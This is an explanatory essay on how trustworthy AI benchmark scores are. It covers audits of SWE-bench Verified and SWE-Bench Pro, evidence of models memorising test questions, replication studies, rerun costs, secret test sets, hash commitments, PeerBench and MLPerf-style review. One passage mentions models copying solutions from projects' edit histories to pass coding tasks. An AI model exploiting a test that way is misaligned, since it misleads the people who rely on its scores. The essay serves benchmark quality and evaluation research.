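One remedy would be for outside organisations to run every test that a company reports at a launch. The company would choose the tests and give the testers access to the model at least a week before release. The testers would run the tests in a standard way and publish the results on launch day. If the company wanted to use its own harness, the testers would report that score next to the standard one. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, and no company would have a seat on the testers' boards.

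Car makers and listed companies already accept similar outside checks. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars since 1997. A Volvo earned its top rating five months after manufacturers complained that no car ever could. Testing is voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. Euro NCAP has revised its tests several times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. In accounting, the United States adopted common rules after the Great Depression and in 2002 created a board to oversee auditors.

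Neither comparison fits AI perfectly. A car designed for the crash test is safer in at least that kind of crash, while a model that has seen the test questions can score higher without getting any better. It is also hard to confirm that testers received the same model customers get, as the Llama 4 episode on Arena showed. Financial auditors examine a company's own records, but outside testers would not.

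Companies may also see little reason to join while vague methods help all of them. Large customers could change this by refusing to buy models that no outsider has tested. Relying on a few testers is risky, since a mistake in one tester's software would affect every company's score.

Parts of the arrangement already exist. Artificial Analysis helped OpenAI test three models before their release in July 2026, as it disclosed in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The Center for AI Safety runs all the models on its public dashboard in the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But the coding test it adopted for the dashboard later turned out to have hundreds of broken tasks, which a uniform setup can't correct for.

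### Two coding tests that failed inspection

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to stop too.

OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the automatic tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. The tests for one task, for example, rejected any fix that lacked a function called `get_annotation`. In 26 others, the tests checked for additional features that the description had left out.

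OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 tasks it did not audit have no faults, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One needed a setting in the web software Django that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the setting was added in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, wrote out details of the task description and the exact fix.

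A model could have learned about Django from its public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but in either case its score would overstate how well it repairs unfamiliar software. A second team that ran the same 500 tasks would have confirmed the published scores without detecting this problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* identifies Scale AI as the benchmark's developer. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026.

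OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The 445 tasks that the filter passed were not reviewed as closely, so they may include more broken ones.

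These faults do not all lower the score. The best model passed 80.3% of 731 tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of its passes came from broken tasks. For 9.4% of the tasks, about 69, the fault the engineers cited most often was tests so weak that they accept incomplete repairs. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 passes came from tasks with other faults, such as hidden requirements, which the model might have inferred from the surrounding code or memorized.

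Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro earlier, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Other teams therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate scores, or check the engineers' judgement. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail.

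A repair can also pass sound tests and still be unusable. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs as if they were real submissions. The maintainers would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. Some of their objections were about code quality, which the tests don't measure.

### New questions

Writing new questions is a better test of whether a score reflects ability, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into categories. Researchers had been competing on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that their models had become too closely adapted to those images.

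Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and period as the originals. They hired workers on the same platform to check the labels and gave them the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best models dropping from 83% to 72%. The drop was about as large as the gains from five years of progress on the benchmark.

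Three things could have caused it. Chance was not enough, since with 10,000 images it would move a score by about 1 point. If researchers had adapted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. In fact they lost slightly less. The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

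A model that scored 80% on the old test would score 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score 57.5%. The gap between them would widen from 10 points to 11.1.

That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest images they had collected. They had followed the original instructions but had not made an equally difficult test. A lower score on new questions is therefore not enough to prove that a model memorised the old ones.

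The same problem affects newer coding tests. When the benchmark DeepSWE appeared in May 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on it, compared with 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat took this as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated some models' scores. The gap could also mean that DeepSWE's tasks were too hard for a small model.

By November 2026, better models had high scores on DeepSWE too. Another test, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in a rerun of both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops of 15.8 and 13.3 points are close to those on ImageNet, so the changed tasks may simply be harder.

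The same study has more direct evidence of leaked material. In 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for the previous model, Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, and some may have innocent explanations. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for writing a piece in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though harmony textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices.

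The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave four of them questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. For HumanEval, an older coding test, it reproduced 96.3% of the problems and their official solutions word for word, including the misspelling "examble".

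The study then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the averages.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this does not prove that it is the weakest of the four, because it would probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the adjustment cuts its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. However, 80.1% of the questions had leaked, so the highest adjusted score it could have received was 19.9%. It got about 86% of the questions it did not recite right, but it may have seen those in training too, so that figure is not a clean measure either. The recitation is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show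 how much the leak raised the score.

### When rankings survive

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the order of the models hardly changed. The model ranked first on the old test fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt treats this as a general feature of the field's older benchmarks, and argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, rather than scores, are the main thing people can learn from a benchmark about performance elsewhere. Researchers have also built a deliberately different image collection, ImageNot, and trained the important models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

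Models can keep roughly the same ranking on a new test that is harder for all of them, because their scores fall together. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording benchmark questions lowered language models' scores but left their order largely intact.

A stable ranking is most useful to someone choosing between two models. It isn't enough for a hospital to judge whether the better one makes few enough mistakes, or for a safety team to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because those decisions depend on the score itself.

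Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as reliable as those from ImageNet. One reason is that nobody outside the companies that make the models knows what each one was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar questions. Hardt proposes training all the models on the same practice material before the test. This is possible for downloadable models, but outsiders usually can't do it with the leading commercial ones.

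The second reason is that many rankings now combine several tasks, which can cause problems also seen in voting. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and on each task a model gets a point for every rival it beats. A leads by 3 points to 2. Now add a weak model, C, that comes last on the three tasks A wins but finishes between B and A on the other two. A now has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

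Stricter marking can also reorder models. *SWE-ABS* (2026), an ICML paper, used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests were stricter on 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs. The scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank, with the leader dropping to fifth. Some of the new tests might reject good repairs, and a small change can reorder agents with nearly equal scores. But the weak tests had evidently helped some agents more than others, and that kind of error makes a ranking unreliable.

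### What a rerun costs

In 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers (*Benchmarking Costs Climb*). Testing agents can cost far more, though the price depends heavily on the benchmark. Three benchmarks from 2026 show the range. *CFAgentBench* tests agents on construction finance, *EarthVerse* on earth science and natural hazards, and *AutoformBench* on translating advanced mathematics into a language that a computer can check.

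| Benchmark | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | One model, 40 tasks, five attempts each | $0.78 to about $57 |
| *EarthVerse* | One model | $43 to $3,272 |
| *AutoformBench* | One model, 341 tasks, average of nine models | About $14,000 |

Running the nine models on AutoformBench cost $125,606 in total, or about $41 per task attempted. Nearly 62% of the money went to failed attempts.

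The cost of rerunning a benchmark depends as much on the model as on the benchmark. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on its Intelligence Index, at average costs of $3.26 and $7.63 per task respectively. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro had cost $0.04 per task on the version of the index then in use (Artificial Analysis). Checking a cheap open-weight model therefore often costs only a few dollars, but the most expensive models' scores attract the most attention.

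Repeating benchmark runs multiplies their cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. Running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000. The article also reports that one run of a frontier model on GAIA can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' yearly travel budget. Some checks cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

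*The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs shut out academics and have helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis to grow. Sometimes a company with an interest in the result pays for the runs. OpenRouter, which connects customers to many model hosts, supplied the credits when Epoch AI compared hosts on OpenRouter's platform. Epoch AI disclosed this, kept control of what it published, and reported several faults in models reached through OpenRouter.

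Evaluators can save money by using fewer questions. For MMLU, researchers have estimated scores on 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%. This works less well for agents, because each task is long and its outcome varies from run to run. The Hugging Face article reports that the best method so far, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, reduces costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

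A spot check can cost even less if it only needs to catch a large exaggeration. If a company reports 80% on 500 tasks, an outsider could rerun 100 of them, chosen at random, and get a score with a margin of error of about 7 points. At AutoformBench's average of $41 per task, this would cost $4,100 instead of $20,500 for the full set. The rerun would catch the exaggeration if the true score were 65%, but not if it were 77%.

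### AI agents as checkers

AI agents could do some of the checking, such as installing software, reading tasks and comparing results. They wouldn't reduce the price of running the tested model, and they cost money to use.

AI agents already help with audits. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, investigator agents could open each project, run its tests and study models' failed attempts. Under a researcher's supervision, they identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the benchmark separately identified 249. The agents were worst at noticing tests that were too weak, a fault that leaves scores too high if missed. They flagged it in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with the engineers' 9.4%. The agents were built on Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and were auditing a test on which OpenAI's models compete, but the engineers' separate review makes this less of a concern.

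Other systems try to judge from a paper alone whether anyone could repeat the work. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each paper into a diagram that connects its data, methods, experiments and results. The system gives one score for how fully the paper describes each step and another for how well the steps connect. It multiplies the two and takes the square root, so a paper must do well on both to get a high overall score. Riehl and colleagues tried it on 213 articles from *ReScience C*, a journal in which researchers report their attempts to reproduce published computations.

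ARA's accuracy was about 61% on three sets of papers with known outcomes. That is too low for deciding whether to trust a result, though ARA might help an editor notice missing details. Because ARA doesn't rerun anything, it also can't detect when a benchmark paper describes every setting perfectly but reports a score that nobody can obtain.

Agents have improved much faster at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI systems detect known errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025 the best systems found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found about 83%, and in July one version of OpenAI's Codex found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

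The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. The systems missed more errors when a paper had several, as a careless benchmark paper might. Their stated confidence was also too unreliable to show when a human should check the results.

A system that finds nearly every error may also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them faulty, and an agent detects 99% of the faulty ones but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 145 tasks, 95 of them sound. An engineer would have to read all 145, though that is much less work than reading 1,000. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms, but with an older model than the one that reached 99%.

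An agent can check a policy paper's claims against the data and code behind them, but finding a wrong answer in a chemistry benchmark requires knowledge of chemistry. As with Alibaba's audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a checker that makes the same mistakes as the tested models could inflate their scores. Using checkers from different companies would reduce this risk, and human experts could focus on the questions where the checkers disagree.

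## Open methods and secret test questions

OpenAI's engineers and AI agents found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by reading them. But companies can train models on any task the public can read, so evaluators have to decide which parts of a test to publish.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Advocates of openness argue that a score is evidence of ability only if other people could find errors in it. That requires access to the questions, the harness and the model's answers, so they say evaluators should publish all three.

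A reader can reasonably trust an evaluator with a good record without repeating its tests, just as people trust a laboratory's blood test. But that record means little unless outsiders have checked some of the earlier scores.

Outsiders who know how a benchmark's makers chose its questions can also find some faults without seeing the questions. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage against later ones. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of a large set of questions, and A's successes are unrelated to B's. If the makers remove every question that A solves, A scores about 0% on the rest while B still scores about 50%.

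The argument for secrecy is that published questions can end up in models' training data, and the score then stops measuring ability. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in 57% of cases. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two coding benchmarks, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. The gap was 32% to 62.5%, though familiar kinds of problem may also be easier.

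Some test questions are too dangerous to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, cites questions about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks as examples. It recommends that evaluators describe how they made and checked such questions, and perhaps publish invented examples.

The two arguments conflict over the questions, but hardly at all over the rest of the method.

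| Material | Faults it can reveal | Would publishing it help a model cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Wrong answers, unclear wording | Yes |
| The model's answers | Scoring mistakes | Yes, if they give away the questions |
| Harness and settings | Unfair or unusual test conditions | Rarely |
| Number of runs, including failed ones | Selective reporting | No |
| Funding and access to the questions | Conflicts of interest | No |
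| Error estimates | Leads that are due to chance | No |

Keeping a harness secret doesn't make a company's score more accurate, though the company may have commercial reasons for doing so. An evaluator can also publish a record of changes to its methods without revealing any test questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

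### Ways to combine them

The simplest compromise is to publish some of the questions. ISED suggests comparing a model's scores on the published and withheld parts. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 questions, publishes 400 at random and keeps the other 100 secret. A later model scores 90% on the published questions and 75% on the secret ones. The standard error of that difference is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The random split also makes unequal difficulty an unlikely explanation, which avoids the problem Recht and colleagues had when their new ImageNet pictures turned out to be harder.

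But the secret part is small, so the 75% figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. ISED also warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme to run hidden tests of AI models as a third party. According to its road map (NIST (2026)), an organisation with unpublished data submits the data and a task, and a developer submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment and publishes the score with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and the results may not carry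 over to other tasks.

Readers have to trust that the answer key is right and that nobody leaked the data. Leaks are less likely if the developer gives the testers the model, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives the questions.

Models can become too closely adapted even to a hidden test if its questions never change, as Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*. One reason is that a company can submit many variants of a model and keep the one that scores highest, as on Arena. If it submits 100 variants that each have an 80% chance of solving any of 500 questions, the highest score will be about 84.5% by luck alone. The tester can limit this by restricting the number of submissions, and should publish how many each company made.

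The LiveBench benchmark adds new questions every month and publishes the old ones. Outsiders can then check the answer key, but people may already have acted on the scores. Until the questions are published, readers have to trust that no company saw them early.

Changing the questions also makes old and new scores harder to compare, because the new questions may be easier or more difficult. The evaluator can rerun older models on the new questions if those models are still available.

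An evaluator can publish a hash of a secret test and later use it to prove that the test has not changed. This is called a cryptographic commitment. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins `d7a8fbb3`, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes that to `ef537f25`.

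For a benchmark, the procedure could go like this:

1. On March 1, the evaluator puts 500 questions, the answer key and the scoring program into one file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's 64-character hash.
2. In April, it tests the models and publishes their scores.
3. In June, it publishes the file, and anyone can calculate the hash and compare it with the one from March.

If the evaluator changed a single answer after seeing the results, the hashes won't match. The random string matters most when the secret is short. Without the string, an outsider could find a committed multiple-choice answer by hashing A, B, C and D.

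A matching hash does not show that the questions were good or that the evaluator kept them from a favoured company. The evaluator could also have published hashes of ten tests in March and revealed only the one with the most convenient results. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to announce in advance which hash belongs to which test.

An evaluator that wants to keep most of its questions secret can hash each one separately and reveal a random sample. If 10 of the 500 answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator should use a public source of random numbers to draw the sample, since it might otherwise reveal only its best questions.

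**Confidential inspection.** Evaluators can also show secret questions to a few outsiders who promise not to share them. ISED distinguishes what the public should see from what evaluators can share with the model's developer and with trusted bodies such as governments. Inspectors can find wrong answers before anyone relies on the scores, which a hash can't do. But readers have to trust the inspectors' competence and independence, which they can judge better if the evaluator publishes the inspectors' names and full conclusions.

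### PeerBench

PeerBench, the platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, uses hashes, confidential inspection and later publication together. They compare it to a supervised exam such as the SAT, and want it to exist alongside open benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* was a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, and a prototype of the platform is online. A test goes through five steps:

1. A contributor writes questions and a scoring program, and the platform records a hash of both.
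2. Every registered model answers the questions once. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see a small part of the test, for example as images, which are harder to copy. They rerun the scoring and rate the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2.
4. The platform averages the ratings, with more weight for reviewers who have better reputations, and decides how much the test should count.
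5. The test stays in a pool for newly registered models. When it retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

The weight of a test depends on its average rating and on its contributor's reputation:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)

A negative weight counts as zero. A newcomer with no reputation who writes a test with the top rating of 2 gets a weight of 1.4. Reputation is mainly the sum of past ratings, so 200 tests rated 1 are enough to reach the maximum. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test rated 0. If three equally reputable reviewers rate that contributor's next test −1, −1 and 0, its weight is still 0.13, so it would affect the models' scores even though two reviewers gave it the lowest rating. Ignoring reputation whenever the average rating is negative would fix this problem. Wohnig and colleagues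 say the formula is open to change.

The incentives for reviewers are a more serious weakness. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final average ratings of the same tests. This exposes people who rate at random, but it also penalises a reviewer who notices a fault that everyone else missed.

Suppose four tests have average ratings of 2, 1, 0 and 2. A reviewer who gives exactly those ratings has a correlation of 1 with the averages. Another reviewer agrees about the first three tests but finds that the fourth has a faulty answer key, and rates it −1. If we ignore this reviewer's small effect on the averages, their correlation is only 0.13.

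Reviewers can also see the ratings others have given the same test, so copying them is easy and safe. The proposal even lets the platform take the deposits of reviewers who systematically deviate from the consensus. But a reviewer who rates every test one point too high keeps a perfect correlation. PeerBench could reduce these problems by hiding ratings until all reviewers have finished, and by rewarding reviewers whose objections prove correct after the test is published.

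The hash in step 1 also comes too late to prevent some cheating. A contributor can try questions on publicly available models, keep those that favour one model, and only then submit the test. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that people who write questions after a model appears can choose them to help or harm it. They hope that comparing scores across contributors will expose this, but this would be difficult if a contributor tests an ability that nobody else tests.

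The fairest method would be to write the questions before any of the models are released, test all the models at once and never reuse the questions. But developers would then have to wait for the next round, and contributors would have to keep writing good questions. PeerBench's prototype instead mostly tests models as they arrive. A company could therefore train its second model on questions its first model has already answered, so the second model's score is preliminary until PeerBench has retired every question that predates the model's arrival.

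PeerBench would also need money for question writers, computing and a central server. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing neutral organisation, such as NIST or MLCommons, could run it with support from small fees and public funds. MLCommons is an industry association that already organises reviews of benchmark results.

### MLPerf

MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the hardware and software that AI models run on. Its inference tests measure how quickly a system runs a trained model. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes them as "open-source and peer-reviewed", but the reviewers are mainly the companies that submitted competing results. MLCommons schedules new results about every six months (MLCommons, *MLPerf Inference*).

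Under MLCommons' rules as of 2024, companies submit their code, a description of the system and the logs of their runs. Competitors then have a week to file objections. The review committee decides on them over the next week, and companies have part of a third week to correct or withdraw their results. In both 2022 rounds listed in the rules, MLCommons published the results 26 days after submission.

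Every company that submits a result has a seat on the committee. If discussion fails, each company gets one vote, even on objections to its own results. The rules call this "balance of interests" and present it as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. People without a result in the round vote only to break a tie, and if none of them can, a random number generator decides.

MLCommons also has some results audited. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, describes how an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, checks that the system matches its description and reruns chosen tests. By convention, a difference of more than 2% is significant. The auditor can also remove part of the AI model to test whether the system is reusing stored results. If it isn't, its answers should become much worse while its speed stays about the same.

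Language-model companies could adopt much of this. Competitors know the tricks for raising a score and have a strong reason to expose them. A review of the harness, the settings and the number of runs would not reveal any secret questions. Companies could submit logs for the public benchmarks, and a neutral tester could run the secret ones.

Language model developers could not safely share secret test questions with each other, because a model that has seen a question in training may only need to repeat a memorized answer. Chips don't have this problem to the same degree. Even if its makers know the MLPerf workload in advance, a chip still has to do the calculations, unless the makers cheat by storing results.

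The 2% limit would not work for most language-model tests either. For a score of 80%, it allows a difference of 1.6 points. On a 500-question test, the difference between two single runs can have a standard error of up to 2.5 points because a model's answers vary randomly, so an honest company could easily fail. The limit would have to depend on the number of questions and runs.

MLPerf also allows selective reporting, because companies can withdraw results after review and before publication. The committee's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether competitors reviewed each other leniently. A version for language models should at least publish the number of withdrawn results.

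Companies that did not want to wait 26 days could publish their scores immediately and mark them as unreviewed. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* already require anyone who publishes an MLPerf result without submitting it for review to disclose that it is "unverified".

### Rules for reporting scores

Most proposals for language models would give readers more information without setting up a new testing system. Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every score would come with the results of any inspection of the benchmark, any hidden requirements in its tests, the checks for leaked questions and the remaining uncertainty. The company would also report a separate score for the more reliable tasks, if there are any.

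Companies already have part of this information. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised. Under Ganhotra's rule, Anthropic would also have to report a score on the cleaner tasks.

The rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it built or checked the test. It could have described the tasks and how it checked them without publishing the tasks themselves. However, a company that writes its own audit trail can still leave things out.

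*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators submit their scores, settings, error estimates and contamination checks for outside review. An independent evaluator would review each submission, and another would rerun 2% of them, including at least one from each organisation per cycle. A governing body would settle disagreements.

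Those two requirements can both be met only if organisations submit an average of at least 50 results each per cycle. If 11 developers each submitted one model a month, rerunning 2% of the year's 132 submissions would mean two or three reruns, too few to cover every developer. A small programme should therefore start with one rerun per developer and ignore the percentage.

The reruns would also miss moderate exaggeration. Raza and colleagues flag a result only if the rerun falls outside the evaluator's reported confidence interval. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, that interval is about 76.5% to 83.5%, so a rerun that gave 77% would pass. A better limit would use only the variation between runs on the same questions, as in the GPQA-Diamond comparison. Raza and colleagues acknowledge they still need to test the framework in practice.

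NIST's guidance has more official standing, but it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The International Network's July guidance builds on the draft for outside evaluators. It advises them to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers, which would help catch errors by AI graders.

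In AI 800-3, a report on statistics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its expected accuracy on similar questions. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include a confidence interval for the expected accuracy.

| Rules | Who checks the results | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | Competitors, with some audits | In use for hardware and software |
| NIST's hidden tests | NIST runs them | Started in July 2026 with one model |
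| PeerBench | Reviewers, then the public | Prototype |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Readers | Proposal |
| Raza and colleagues' framework | Independent reviewers, with some reruns | Proposal |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Nobody | Voluntary guidance, published as a draft |
| International Network's guidance | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |

Unlike voluntary guidance, the MLPerf rules are enforceable, because MLCommons controls the MLPerf name and sets conditions for using it. The makers of a language-model benchmark could try the same approach and let companies advertise a score under the benchmark's name only if they publish their harness, settings and number of runs. A company could respond by choosing a benchmark with fewer conditions, so this would work best for a test that customers already ask about.
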